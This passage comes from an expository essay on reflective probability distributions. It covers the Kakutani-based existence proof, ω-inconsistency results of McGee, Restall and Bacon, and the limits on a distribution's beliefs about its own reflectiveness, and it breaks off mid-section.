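Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem in 1941 to maps whose values are sets. Let K be a set of points in n-dimensional space, and let F assign to each point x of K a subset F(x) of K. By the theorem, some x belongs to F(x) if the following conditions hold.

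- K is non-empty, convex and compact. A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In a compact set, every sequence of points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set.
- Each F(x) is non-empty and convex.
- F has a closed graph. This means that if x₁, x₂, … converges to x, and y₁, y₂, … converges to y, and each yₙ belongs to F(xₙ), then y belongs to F(x).

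Brouwer's theorem is the case in which each F(x) contains a single point, since a closed graph then amounts to continuity.

The conditions on K exclude some obvious counterexamples. A quarter turn moves every point of a circle, but a circle without its interior is not convex. Adding 1 moves every point of the number line, but the line is not compact.

The map for G shows why the theorem needs the conditions on F, since changing F at the single point p is enough to remove the fixed point.

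| F(p) | Condition that fails |
| --- | --- |
| the empty set | non-empty values |
| {0, 1} | convex values |
| {0} | closed graph: for numbers x just below p, F(x) contains 1, but F(p) does not |

If G had to be simply true or false, we would get the set {0, 1}, which violates the convexity condition. Exact reflection would give the set {0}, because if P(G) = p, then P(⌜G⌝) < p would have to have probability 0. This violates the closed-graph condition. The two changes to Tarski's setting, probabilities and open intervals, are there to satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's theorem.

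A probability distribution assigns a value to each of infinitely many sentences, so it is a point in an infinite-dimensional space. Kakutani's original theorem covers only finitely many dimensions, so the proof needs the generalisation by Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg. Its conditions are the same, except that the surrounding space must be a locally convex Hausdorff space, as the space of assignments below is.

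### The space of coherent distributions

Let L be a language with countably many symbols, and let T be a consistent theory in L that can express statements about rational numbers and the codes of sentences. T could be Peano arithmetic or ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Let L′ be L with the new symbol P added.

The proof starts with the set of all assignments of numbers from 0 to 1 to the sentences of L′, including assignments that violate the laws of probability. A sequence of assignments P₁, P₂, … converges to P if Pₙ(φ) converges to P(φ) for each sentence φ, though convergence may be much slower for some sentences than for others. With this notion of convergence, the set is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. Because L′ has only countably many sentences, one can also prove this by taking subsequences for one sentence after another, as in the argument for Łukasiewicz logic.

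Let A be the set of coherent distributions that give probability 1 to every sentence of T. This set takes the place of K in the theorem.

- A is non-empty. T is consistent, so it has a model. Interpret the symbol P in that model in any way at all, and give probability 1 to the sentences that come out true and 0 to the others.
- A is convex. A mixture of two distributions, say 30% of one and 70% of the other, comes from the same mixture of their underlying measures. It is therefore coherent, and it gives T's sentences probability 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.
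- A is compact. Each requirement for membership is an equation between finitely many probabilities, such as P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). If every member of a convergent sequence satisfies such an equation, so does the limit. A is therefore a closed subset of a compact set, which makes it compact.

The reader who pointed out the limit to finitely many dimensions also questioned whether A is convex, since the reflective distributions need not form a convex set. The objection does not apply to A, which contains all coherent distributions that give T probability 1, reflective or not. But the truth-teller H shows that the reflective distributions alone are not convex. Reflection allows H only the probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1, and mixing 75% of a distribution with P(H) = 0 and 25% of one with P(H) = 1 gives P(H) = 0.25. This is why the proof imposes reflection through the map rather than by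 restricting the space to reflective distributions.

### The map

For each P in A, let R(P) be the set of all true interval statements about P, meaning all sentences a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b where φ is a sentence of L′, a and b are rational numbers, and P(φ) lies between a and b. In the proof that Soares sketches in the *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, the map f sends P to the set of all distributions Q in A that give probability 1 to every sentence in R(P).

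For example, suppose P(φ) = 0.62. Then any Q in f(P) assigns probability 1 to 0.6 < P(⌜φ⌝) < 0.7, but Q(φ) itself might be 0.1, because Q only has to describe P correctly, not itself. If P belongs to f(P), however, then P describes itself correctly, which is exactly open-interval reflection. We still have to show that f has a fixed point.

**The set f(P) is non-empty for every P.** Given P, take a model of T and interpret the new symbol as the function that sends the code of each sentence φ to the number P(φ) and everything else to 0. Every sentence in R(P) is then true, and T remains true because its axioms do not contain the new symbol. Let Q give probability 1 to the sentences of L′ that are true in this model and 0 to the rest. Then Q belongs to f(P).

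One gap in this argument is that the model may have no element that stands for the exact value of P(φ), for instance if T is a theory of arithmetic and the value is irrational. But any finite part of R(P) requires only that the probabilities of finitely many sentences lie in certain open intervals, and we can always choose rational numbers that do. So T is consistent with every finite part of R(P) and therefore, by the compactness theorem, with all of R(P). A model of T and R(P) together supplies the required Q.

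The Q in this argument takes only the values 0 and 1. It cannot be a fixed point, because a reflective distribution must give the liar with threshold 0.3 a probability of 0.3.

**The values of f are convex.** If two distributions in A each give probability 1 to every sentence in R(P), then so does any mixture of them. The mixture is in A because A is convex.

**The graph of f is closed.** The draft originally proved this by finding, around each point outside the graph, a region that does not meet the graph. Fallenstein suggested an argument with sequences, which Christiano found cleaner and adopted. Suppose that P₁, P₂, … converges to P, that Q₁, Q₂, … converges to Q, and that each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ). We must show that Q belongs to f(P).

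1. Since A is closed, P and Q are both in A.
2. Take any sentence in R(P). It has the form a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b, where P(φ) lies strictly between a and b.
3. The numbers Pₙ(φ) converge to P(φ). From some n onwards they therefore also lie strictly between a and b. **This step needs open intervals.**
4. For all those n, the sentence a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b is also in R(Pₙ), so Qₙ gives it probability 1.
5. The probabilities that the Qₙ give this sentence converge to the one that Q gives it, so Q gives it probability 1 as well.

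Step 3 would fail with closed intervals. Suppose Pₙ(φ) = 0.3 − 1/(10n). These values converge to 0.3, which lies in [0.3, 0.4], but none of them lies in that interval. The distributions Qₙ could then all give probability 0 to the statement that P(⌜φ⌝) is at least 0.3, and so could their limit.

All the conditions of the theorem now hold, so some P in A belongs to f(P). This P is coherent, gives probability 1 to T, and satisfies open-interval reflection for every sentence of L′.

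The proof covers liar sentences without mentioning them. T proves that G is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3, so every distribution in A gives these two sentences the same probability. Any fixed point must therefore satisfy the equations for G and all other self-referential sentences.

### Finitely many sentences at a time

The infinite-dimensional theorem is convenient but not essential. One can list the sentences of L′ as φ₁, φ₂, … and first require reflection only for φ₁ to φₖ. A candidate is then a list of k numbers, and Kakutani's original theorem supplies a distribution Pₖ in A that is reflective about those k sentences. Doing this for every k gives a sequence P₁, P₂, … in A. Because A is compact, some subsequence converges to a distribution P in A. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₖ(φ) for all large enough k in the subsequence. Those Pₖ give probability 1 to a < P(⌜φ⌝)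 < b, so their limit P does too.

The same strategy failed at the limit in Łukasiewicz logic because the value of "for every n, φ(n)" had to be the infimum of the values of its infinitely many instances. But in a coherent distribution, the probability of "for every n, φ(n)" can be lower than the limit of the probabilities of finite conjunctions of its instances, because some models contain numbers beyond the ordinary ones.

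### Measures and topology

Fallenstein uses sequences to show that the graph is closed. This does not work in every topological space, because some have subsets that contain the limits of all their convergent sequences but are not closed. The reader who asked about convexity both raised this problem and resolved it. Because L′ has countably many sentences, the space of assignments is metrizable, meaning that its topology comes from a distance, and in such a space sequences are enough. The distance between two assignments can be defined as half their difference on φ₁, plus a quarter of their difference on φ₂, plus an eighth of their difference on φ₃, and so on.

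A commenter on Soares's walkthrough worried about the draft's definition of coherence, which uses a measure over models. A language such as L has models of every infinite size, too many to form a set. Using complete consistent theories instead avoids this problem, because each theory is a set of sentences.

Fallenstein worked out how a coherent P fits with standard probability theory. For each sentence φ, let [φ] be the set of complete consistent theories that contain φ. These sets are the basic open sets of a topology on the complete consistent theories. The resulting space, called a Stone space, is compact by the compactness theorem. A coherent P gives a weight to each set [φ]. To be an ordinary probability measure, it must extend to all the sets that can be built from these by taking complements and countable unions.

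By a standard theorem, P extends to a unique measure μ if the probabilities P(φₙ) tend to 0 whenever [φ₁], [φ₂], … is a shrinking sequence of sets with no theory in common. Every coherent P satisfies this condition. Suppose the probabilities instead stayed above some positive number. Then every φₙ would be consistent. Each φₙ implies all the earlier ones, so any finite number of them would be consistent together, and by compactness some complete theory would contain them all. This contradicts the assumption that the sets have no theory in common. This second proof that μ exists does not use the procedure that builds a theory at random.

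Fallenstein showed that convergence sentence by sentence is equivalent to weak convergence of measures, a standard notion that requires the average of every continuous function to converge. The function that is 1 on [φ] and 0 elsewhere is continuous, because [φ] and its complement [¬φ] are both open. Its average is the probability of φ, so weak convergence implies convergence for each sentence. Conversely, any open set is a union of countably many disjoint sets of the form [φ], and finitely many of these carry almost all of its probability. Convergence on those few sets gives the lower bound on the open set's probability that weak convergence requires.

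### Axioms that mention P

The theorem assumes that T is a theory in the original language L, which restricts how one can reason about P. PA has an induction axiom for each formula of its language, and ZFC has an axiom for each formula that lets one form the set of all members of a given set that satisfy the formula. If T contains these axioms only for formulas of L, then one cannot use induction on a statement about P or form the set of all sentences on some list that have a probability above 1/2.

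Fallenstein noticed the gap and proposed allowing T to contain axioms with the symbol P, as long as T is consistent with R(P) for every coherent P. The proof that f(P) is non-empty requires this consistency. An earlier version of the proposal required only that T be consistent with each interval statement separately. This is too weak, because T might then contain an axiom that two particular interval statements are not both true.

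PA and ZFC meet the condition even when their schemes are extended to formulas containing P. Any finite part of R(P) constrains the probabilities of only finitely many sentences, so it can be satisfied by interpreting P as a function that gives each of these sentences a suitable rational number and everything else 0. This function is definable in L by listing its finitely many non-zero values. Replacing P with that definition turns every new axiom from the extended schemes into one that T already had. Compactness then extends the result from finite parts to all of R(P).

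Some other axioms would make f(P) empty for some distributions P. Christiano's example posits a set S for which "x is a member of S" is always as probable as "x is not a member of x". Taking S itself as x shows that "S is a member of S" must have probability 1/2. Most coherent distributions give this sentence some other probability, so f(P) would be empty for them and the proof would not work as it stands.

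The same difficulty arises if a formula of L defines P in place of the new symbol. T may prove facts about the values the formula defines that contradict R(P), and f(P) would then be empty. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, identifies non-emptiness as the crucial condition and secures it with a formula that first searches for a proof in T ruling out some finite list of values for that formula. If the search finds one, the formula takes exactly those values. T could then prove both that the formula takes these values and that it doesn't, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore can't rule out any finite list, so every f(P) is non-empty and a reflective distribution is definable in the original language, at least when T is as strong as set theory.

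### What the proof does not provide

The proof is nonconstructive. It establishes that a reflective P exists without giving a method for finding its values, even approximately.

Applying the map repeatedly to a starting distribution need not lead to a fixed point. In the one-sentence case, starting from x = 0 gives 1, then 0, then 1, and the sequence never gets closer to p. The liar sentence alternates in the same way in the revision theory of truth. Kripke's construction reaches its fixed point by repetition because each stage only adds to the one before. Neither F nor f has this property, but the fixed-point theorem doesn't require it, since it depends only on the shape of the space and of the graph.

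The theorem also does not pick out one of the several distributions that truth-tellers allow. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* defines a particular one by listing all the sentences and choosing, among the reflective distributions, those that give the first sentence the lowest probability, then among these the ones that give the second sentence the lowest probability, and so on. A lowest value always exists because the fixed points form a compact set. The choice is arbitrary because it depends on the order of the list. The truth-teller H gets probability 0 if it comes first and probability 1 if "not H" comes first. Such a definition does not provide a way to calculate P, and no program can calculate a distribution that is coherent relative to PA.

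### The parallel with Nash's theorem

John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Nash's result holds only if players may use mixed strategies, choosing at random with fixed probabilities.

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the opponent wins if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have won by switching. Now let x be the probability that the matcher shows heads. If x is below 1/2, the opponent's best reply is heads, and the matcher's best reply to that is heads with probability 1. If x is above 1/2, the opponent's best reply is tails, and the matcher's best reply is heads with probability 0. At x = 1/2 the opponent does equally well with any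 strategy, so any probability of heads can be a best reply for the matcher, depending on which strategy the opponent picks. The map from x to the matcher's best replies is the map F for the liar with threshold 1/2.

In both proofs, probabilities make the space convex by filling in the points between the definite options. They also make the sets of permitted responses convex, because a mixture of two equally good replies is just as good, and a mixture of two distributions that describe P correctly also describes it correctly.

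The parallel extends to players' indifference at a mixed equilibrium. The matcher does equally well with heads or tails, and the only reason to play each exactly half the time is that any other frequency would give the opponent something to exploit. Likewise, when P(G) = p, the interval statements about P allow G to have any probability, and only the requirement that the distribution describe itself forces that probability to equal p. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) later used the infinite-dimensional theorem in a proof about machines that can query one another's output probabilities. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reworks that proof condition by condition.

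## Why these theories exclude the ordinary numbers

The fixed-point proof uses all complete consistent theories, including those that have only nonstandard models. It cannot leave these out, because Fallenstein proved that any coherent distribution that satisfies open-interval reflection gives probability 0 to the theories that describe the ordinary numbers. Some older theories of truth have the same defect, and philosophers disagree about how serious it is.

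### No weight on standard theories

Call a theory standard if it consists of all the sentences of L′ that are true when the numbers are just 0, 1, 2, … and the symbol P stands for some function from sentences to real numbers between 0 and 1. Any such function will do, whether or not it is the actual distribution. (Arithmetic has no irrational numbers, so there the symbol P becomes a relation that holds between a, φ and b when the function's value for φ lies between a and b.)

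Let G again be equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1.

1. Reflection forces P(G) to be 1, so the sentence P(⌜G⌝) < 1 has probability 1.
2. For every n, P(G) lies between 1 − 1/n and 2. By reflection, P(⌜G⌝) > 1 − 1/n also has probability 1.
3. For each of these sentences, the theories that lack it have total weight 0. The measure μ is countably additive, so countably many sets of weight 0 still have weight 0 when combined.
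4. Theories with a total weight of 1 therefore contain all the sentences at once. In each of them, P(⌜G⌝) is below 1 but above 1 − 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
5. No real number has this property, so none of these theories is standard. The standard theories have total weight 0.

The liar with threshold 0.3 requires infinitesimals only in theories with a total weight of 0.3, but with threshold 1 it requires them in almost every theory. If P also gives probability 1 to the basic fact that a number below 1 is below 1 − 1/n for some n, then almost every theory is ω-inconsistent, because it contains P(⌜G⌝) > 1 − 1/n for every ordinary n and also the statement that this inequality fails for some n.

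In the LessWrong discussion of the draft, tickli reached a similar conclusion using a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is 0. The sentence does have probability 0, but P assigns probability 1 to that value being positive and smaller than every 1/n.

tickli also sketched a proof that no single complete theory has positive probability, standard or not. Take any sentence A with P(A) > 0 and a rational number p between a third and two thirds of P(A). Let B be equivalent to "A, and the probability of 'A and B' is below p". By the usual liar argument, "A and B" has probability exactly p. B therefore splits A into two parts, each with less than two thirds of its probability. Every complete theory contains one of the two parts, and one can split that part again. After k splits, the theory's probability is below (2/3)ᵏ, so it must be 0.

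### Giving up countable additivity

Step 3 needs countable additivity. A finitely additive measure only has to add up correctly over finitely many disjoint sets. One example is the long-run share of the natural numbers that belong to a set. Half of them are even, and each single number has share 0, but all of them together have share 1. (Probabilities based on the revision theory raise the same issue.)

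One can construct a finitely additive measure on the standard theories that satisfies reflection. Let T₀ be the set of sentences that belong to every standard theory. The existence proof works for T₀ even though T₀ contains axioms about P. For any coherent distribution Q, interpreting the symbol P as Q over the ordinary numbers gives a model of T₀ and all the true interval statements about Q. So there is a reflective distribution P that gives probability 1 to T₀.

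Now give the set of standard theories containing φ the weight P(φ).

- This definition is unambiguous. If φ and ψ belong to exactly the same standard theories, then T₀ contains φ ↔ ψ, so P(φ) = P(ψ).
- The weights are finitely additive. If no standard theory contains both φ and ψ, then T₀ contains "not both φ and ψ", so P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).
- Reflection holds. If the weight for φ lies between a and b, then the standard theories containing a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b have weight 1.

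For each n, the set of standard theories in which P(⌜G⌝) lies between 1 − 1/n and 1 has weight 1. But no standard theory belongs to all these sets, so a countably additive measure would have to give their empty intersection weight 1. Among all complete theories, the intersection is not empty, because compactness guarantees a nonstandard theory that belongs to every set.

The nonstandard theories therefore result from combining reflection with countable additivity. But giving up countable additivity does not change the probability of any sentence. P still assigns probability 1 to each sentence on an infinite list, and these sentences cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers, so every standard theory contradicts at least one of them. Plain arithmetic is unaffected, because T₀ contains every true sentence of arithmetic and P gives each one probability 1.

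### McGee's theorem

Vann McGee found a similar limit on truth predicates in *How truthlike can a predicate be?* (1985). His theorem applies to theories in classical logic that contain Robinson arithmetic, a weak fragment of PA without induction, and meet the following conditions.

- If φ is a theorem, then so is "φ is true".
- If ¬φ is true, then φ is not true.
- If φ → ψ and φ are true, then ψ is true.
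- If φ(n) is true for every number n, then "for every n, φ(n)" is true.

All theories that meet these conditions are ω-inconsistent, even though the conditions are much weaker than the T-schema and none of them lets one infer φ from "φ is true".

*A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (Stern 2018) gives a short version of the proof. Call φ ω-true if φ is true, "φ is true" is true, and so on for any number of applications of "true". Arithmetic can express this because a computable function takes n and φ and returns φ with n applications of "true". If φ is ω-true, then φ is true, which is the case n = 0. It is also true that φ is ω-true, because all the statements this generalises over are true and the condition on "for every n" applies.

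Let M be a sentence equivalent to "M is not ω-true".

1. Suppose M is ω-true. Then M is true, and so is the equivalent sentence "M is not ω-true".
2. By the condition on negation, "M is ω-true" is not true.
3. But since M is ω-true, "M is ω-true" is true. This is a contradiction, so the theory proves that M is not ω-true, which is equivalent to M.
4. Because M is a theorem, so are "M is true", "'M is true' is true", and so on. The theory thus proves every case of the claim that M is ω-true, and also proves that the claim is false.

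The Friedman–Sheard theory, FS, meets all the conditions, so it is ω-inconsistent. In *Truth without Standard Models*, Barrio and Da Re report Halbach's proof that subsystems of FS have standard models if they limit the number of times its two rules can be applied. The ω-inconsistency arises only when one can apply "true" without limit.

Stern also derives the result from Löb's theorem, using the ω-rule, which lets one infer "for every n, φ(n)" from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. With this rule, ω-truth satisfies the conditions on provability that Löb's proof needs. So if the theory proves "if φ is ω-true, then φ", it proves φ. As in the earlier derivation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, φ can be 0 = 1. The theory proves that 0 = 1 is not true and hence not ω-true, so it proves the conditional and therefore 0 = 1. The ω-rule is valid for the ordinary numbers, so the theory cannot be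 true of them. McGee's theorem is in this sense a version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a point that Stern later found in earlier work by Hannes Leitgeb.

### Restall's theorem

McGee's argument does not work in Łukasiewicz logic, where M can have the value 1/2. The argument twice uses the supposition that M is ω-true, which requires contraction, a rule that Łukasiewicz logic lacks. Restall needed a different sentence, built with a strong "and" that gives two sentences with values x and y the combined value max(0, x + y − 1). If φ has the value 1 − d, then n copies of φ joined by this "and" have the value max(0, 1 − nd).

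Let R be a sentence equivalent to "for some n greater than 1, n copies of R, joined by the strong 'and', are not true". Clemens explains that the diagonal lemma gives such a sentence because a computable function returns the code of the n joined copies. R has no possible value over the ordinary numbers.

| Supposed value of R | Value of n copies | Value R must then have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 for every n | 0 |
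| 1 − d, with d > 0 | 0 once n is at least 1/d | 1 |

The second row still rules out any value below 1 in models with extra numbers, because the ordinary numbers already include a large enough n. R therefore has the value 1 in every model of the theory, and so do n copies of R for each ordinary n. But R also implies that the copies fail to be true for some n, and that n must be nonstandard. Restall called adding such a truth predicate "not pleasing".

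### Bacon's generalisation

Bacon showed that the problem extends to many other logics. The result covers theories that contain the theorems of PA and allow two quantifier rules. In these theories, φ and "φ is true" must also be interchangeable, and "φ → ψ is true" must follow from "if φ is true, then ψ is true".

- If ψ(n) follows from φ(n), then "for some n, ψ(n)" follows from "for some n, φ(n)".
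- From "if φ, then for some n, ψ(n)", one may infer "for some n, if φ, then ψ(n)".

Let K be a sentence equivalent to "for some n, Kₙ is true", where Kₙ is the sentence "if K, then if K, then … 0 = 1" with n copies of "if K". Then if K, some Kₙ is true. The rule for moving the quantifier gives "for some n, if K, then Kₙ is true". Since "if K, then Kₙ" is Kₙ₊₁, some Kₙ₊₁ is true, which implies K. The theory therefore proves K, and so proves that some Kₙ is true. But for each particular n, K and Kₙ together imply 0 = 1.

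The rule for moving the quantifier is the least secure assumption. Intuitionistic logic lacks this rule, but it has contraction, so Curry's paradox rules it out anyway. Bacon identified two fairly strong subsystems of Łukasiewicz logic without the rule. One drops the principle that either φ → ψ or ψ → φ holds, and the other the inference from "not not φ" to φ. Bacon did not establish whether either subsystem can support a truth predicate over the ordinary numbers.

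Reinterpreting the quantifiers does not solve this problem for Łukasiewicz logic. Fjellstad and Olsen (2020), in *IKT^ω and Łukasiewicz-models*, read "for every" as an infinite strong "and", and "there is" as the corresponding infinite "or". They proved that the resulting models are incompatible with a truth predicate that makes each sentence interchangeable with the claim that it is true.

### Infinitesimal truth values

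The LessWrong essay *Infinitesimally False* responds to Restall by adding truth values that are infinitely close to 0 or 1. R could then have the value 1 − ε, where ε is positive but smaller than every ordinary fraction. For each ordinary n, the value of n copies of R is still infinitely close to 1.

This requires a new rule for "for every n", because with infinitesimals some sequences have no greatest lower bound. For example, ε is below all of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/4, …, but so are 2ε, 3ε and so on. The essay instead lets n range up to a fixed infinite number N and takes the minimum value, which is 1 − Nε and occurs at N copies of R. The value of R is 1 minus this minimum, or Nε. Setting Nε equal to 1 − ε gives ε = 1/(N + 1), so R falls just short of being completely true.

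This solves the equation for R but does not show that the whole theory works. The essay raises the concern that quantifiers with an upper limit may no longer describe Peano arithmetic, since adding two numbers below N can give a number above N. The truth predicate might then cover only a smaller theory than the one that contains it, which would bring back a hierarchy. The proposal also does not recover the ordinary numbers, because it includes infinite ones by design.

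### What the results have in common

All three theories are committed to every case of a claim and to the denial of the general claim.

| Theory | Holds for each ordinary n | Also holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reflective distribution | P(⌜G⌝) > 1 − 1/n has probability 1 | "For some n, P(⌜G⌝) ≤ 1 − 1/n" has probability 1 |
| FS | M with n applications of "true" is true | For some n, it is not true |
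| Truth in Łukasiewicz logic | n copies of R are true | For some n, they are not true |

Finite parts of these theories are still compatible with the ordinary numbers. Limited versions of FS have standard models, and any finite number of instances of the T-schema can hold over the ordinary numbers in Łukasiewicz logic. Similarly, any finite set of sentences with probability 1 under the reflective distribution constructed over T₀ can hold together in a standard theory. Otherwise, T₀ would contain the negation of their conjunction, and both the conjunction and its negation would have probability 1, which is impossible. Compactness provides a model for each whole theory, but only by adding nonstandard elements.

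Some of these results are provably connected. According to a review of Leitgeb's *Theories of truth which have no standard models*, the result for FS reduces to a theorem of Albert Visser's, and McGee's theorem parallels Yablo's paradox. Bacon's theorem covers Łukasiewicz logic. But Barrio and Da Re note that Restall's result does not follow from McGee's.

The link between McGee's theorem and the reflective distribution is only an analogy, so Fallenstein's theorem needs its own proof. McGee's conditions can apply to predicates other than truth. Fjellstad (2016), in *ω-Inconsistency without Cuts and Nonstandard Models*, points out that they match standard deontic logic, the logic of what ought to be the case. But "has probability 1" fails the condition on theorems, because G has probability 1 and yet P gives probability 0 to P(⌜G⌝) = 1. "Has probability above 0.999" meets that condition but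 fails the one on conditionals, because two premises that are each just over 0.999 probable can have a conclusion that is only about 0.998 probable.

### Has the theory changed the subject?

Barrio and Da Re argue that ω-inconsistency disqualifies a theory of truth. They accept that every theory of arithmetic has some unintended models, but object to a theory that has only unintended models. Their arguments concern FS and truth in Łukasiewicz logic.

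- Adding a truth predicate to arithmetic should not change what arithmetic is about. If the theory has no standard model, its truth predicate is not a predicate of truth for the ordinary numbers.
- FS proves more true sentences of arithmetic than PA does, including the consistency of PA. This excludes some unintended models, but FS excludes the intended one too, so it does not give a better description of the numbers.
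- In every model, "true" applies to some objects that do not code sentences.
- The predicate "is a sentence" likewise applies to objects that are not sentences, so the theory does not describe its own syntax correctly.
- The theories have false consequences about truth. FS proves that not everything provable in FS is true. In Łukasiewicz logic, the general laws for how truth interacts with "not" and "if … then" fail in every model.

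The consequence about FS follows from McGee's sentence, M. FS proves that every sentence formed by applying "true" to M any number of times is provable in FS. If everything provable in FS were true, all these sentences would be true, so M would be ω-true. But FS proves that M is not ω-true.

Defenders of FS reply that its theorems about ordinary arithmetic are all correct. Michael Sheard did not consider ω-inconsistency a significant obstacle to using such theories. Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten argued that it affects only self-referential sentences about truth, for which intuition is a poor guide. This reply is weak against the last objection, because anyone who accepts FS would want to claim that everything provable in FS is true. One could keep the standard model by using only the limited versions of FS, but then no single theory would allow unlimited applications of "true".

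Shunsuke Yatabe offers a more ambitious defence, based on co-induction. Computer scientists use co-induction to define endless objects, such as infinite streams of data, by specifying how to take off one element at a time. Yatabe argues that a truth predicate lets us define sentences in the same way, and that nonstandard elements are a natural result. Barrio and Da Re reply with a generalised truth-teller, a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is itself ω-true. It has the same endless structure, but one can add it to arithmetic and keep the standard model, so endless definitions are not enough to cause ω-inconsistency.

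Fallenstein suggested that the infinitesimals in the reflective distribution might describe a process in which an agent computes better and better approximations to its own probabilities. For G, the approximations could be 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, and so on. Each is below 1, but the sequence eventually passes any given real number below 1. A construction called an ultrapower turns the sequence into a single nonstandard number that is below 1 but greater than every real number below 1. Rounding it to the nearest real number gives P(G) = 1. Fallenstein called the idea "rather handwavy". It gives the infinitesimals in P's values a meaning but does not explain what the sentences of infinite length in these models would be.

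ω-inconsistency does not always exclude the ordinary numbers. Da Ré (2018), in *Inconsistency, Paraconsistency and ω-Inconsistency*, examines theories that accept some contradictions without accepting every sentence. In one of them, Graham Priest's logic LP, a sentence with the middle of three truth values is both true and false, and so one may assert both it and its negation. Over the ordinary numbers, "M is ω-true" and all its cases have this middle value. One may then assert every case and also deny the general claim, without adding any numbers. The objections about lost subject matter therefore apply only to consistent theories.

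### Keeping the ordinary numbers

The Kripke-Feferman theory has standard models but gives up part of the T-schema. Weakening "if … then" further than Łukasiewicz did makes it possible to keep the whole schema, consistency and the ordinary numbers. *Binary Kripke Semantics for a Strong Logic for Naive Truth* (Middleton 2020) studies TJKᵈ⁺, one of the strongest known logics that allow this. Hartry Field, Harvey Lederman and Tore Øgaard had in effect built the standard model in 2017, while working on set theory.

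Each model of the logic consists of worlds, some of which are accessible from others. "If φ then ψ" holds at a world when ψ holds at every accessible world where φ holds. A world need not be accessible from itself, but to be valid, an argument only has to preserve truth at worlds that are accessible from themselves.

One can still infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ. But the sentence "if φ and φ → ψ, then ψ" is not a law, because φ and φ → ψ can both hold without ψ at a world that is not accessible from itself. So deducing ψ from an assumption φ no longer always establishes φ → ψ. Middleton's rules forbid concluding φ → ψ if the deduction used the assumption to derive a conditional and then applied modus ponens to that conditional. The argument in Curry's paradox does this when it uses the assumption C twice.

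Bacon's rule for moving the quantifier also fails. Every accessible world where φ holds may have some n for which ψ(n) holds, but that n can differ from world to world.

The theory has to reword even induction. The usual single conditional, "if φ(0), and φ(n) always implies φ(n + 1), then φ(n) for every n", has false instances in the standard model when it covers formulas with the truth predicate. The theory instead uses a nested version, "if φ(n) always implies φ(n + 1), then if φ(0), then φ(n) for every n". The two are equivalent in classical logic, so a mathematician used to classical proofs would have to watch for differences that normally do not matter.

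## What the distribution still cannot say about itself

The fixed-point proof uses ordinary mathematics, outside the language L′, to show that some distribution P satisfies open-interval reflection. L′ can also express this principle, because it has a symbol for P and names for its own sentences. We can therefore ask what probability P assigns to that statement.

### Outer and inner reflection

Outer reflection is open-interval reflection, the condition that the function P satisfies.

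Inner reflection makes the same claim using the symbol P throughout. It is a single sentence of L′, written Inner below: for all φ, a and b, if a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b, then P(⌜a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b⌝) = 1. Another sentence, Coh, states that the probabilities are coherent and that every theorem of the base theory T has probability 1.

According to Soares's *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, the 2013 draft already noted that a reflective P cannot give probability 1 to its own reflectiveness. In fact, P must give "Coh and Inner" probability 0. Let G again be equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1.

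1. Reason in T, and suppose that Coh, Inner and G all hold. By G and Coh, −1 < P(⌜G⌝) < 1.
2. By Inner, the sentence −1 < P(⌜G⌝) < 1 has probability 1. That sentence implies G, so by Coh, G has probability 1 too. This contradicts G.
3. T therefore proves that Coh, Inner and G are not all true. So P(G) is at most 1 − P(Coh and Inner).
4. Now suppose that P(Coh and Inner) is positive. Then P(G) < 1, and by outer reflection the sentence P(⌜G⌝) < 1 has probability 1. But that sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.

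A small positive probability for "Coh and Inner" would have been useful, because one could then have conditioned on the statement to raise its probability to 1. One could have hoped to repeat this step with stronger statements.

This limitation is more severe than the one in Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PA is sound, it can neither prove nor refute its own consistency. A reflective P, however, assigns probability 1 to the false claim that P is incoherent or not reflective.

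Coherence need not be the part that fails. One can add Coh to the axioms in the fixed-point proof, because Coh is true whenever the symbol P stands for a coherent distribution over the ordinary numbers. The resulting P gives Coh probability 1 and Inner probability 0. A single case of Inner is already enough to cause the trouble:

if −1 < P(⌜G⌝) < 1, then P(⌜−1 < P(⌜G⌝) < 1⌝) = 1.

This conditional is true of the actual function, since P(G) = 1 makes the "if" part false. But P gives the "if" part probability 1 and the "then" part probability 0, so the whole conditional has probability 0. The "then" part gets probability 0 because, by Coh, the quoted sentence is no more probable than G, and P gives probability 1 to G's probability being below 1. Commenters on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* worked through this example and concluded that some true statements about P have internal versions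 with probability 0.

### Inner reflection alone

A coherent distribution can give probability 1 to both Coh and Inner if it does not have to satisfy outer reflection. To build one, take a reflective distribution Q and interpret the symbol P as Q over the ordinary numbers. Let P\* give probability 1 to the sentences that are true under this interpretation and 0 to the rest. Coh and Inner are true of Q, so P\* gives both probability 1.

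P\* fails outer reflection at G because the symbol P correctly describes the reflective distribution Q, not P\* itself. Since Q(G) = 1, G is false under this interpretation, so P\*(G) = 0. Outer reflection would then require P\* to give probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2, but P\* gives it probability 0.

### Allowing a fixed error

The draft left open whether some weaker principle could be true of P and also have probability 1 under P. An obvious candidate allows a margin of error ε, which is a small positive rational number:

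if a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b, then P(⌜a − ε < P(⌜φ⌝) < b + ε⌝) > 1 − ε.

For any particular φ, a and b, every reflective P gives this sentence probability 1. There are two cases.

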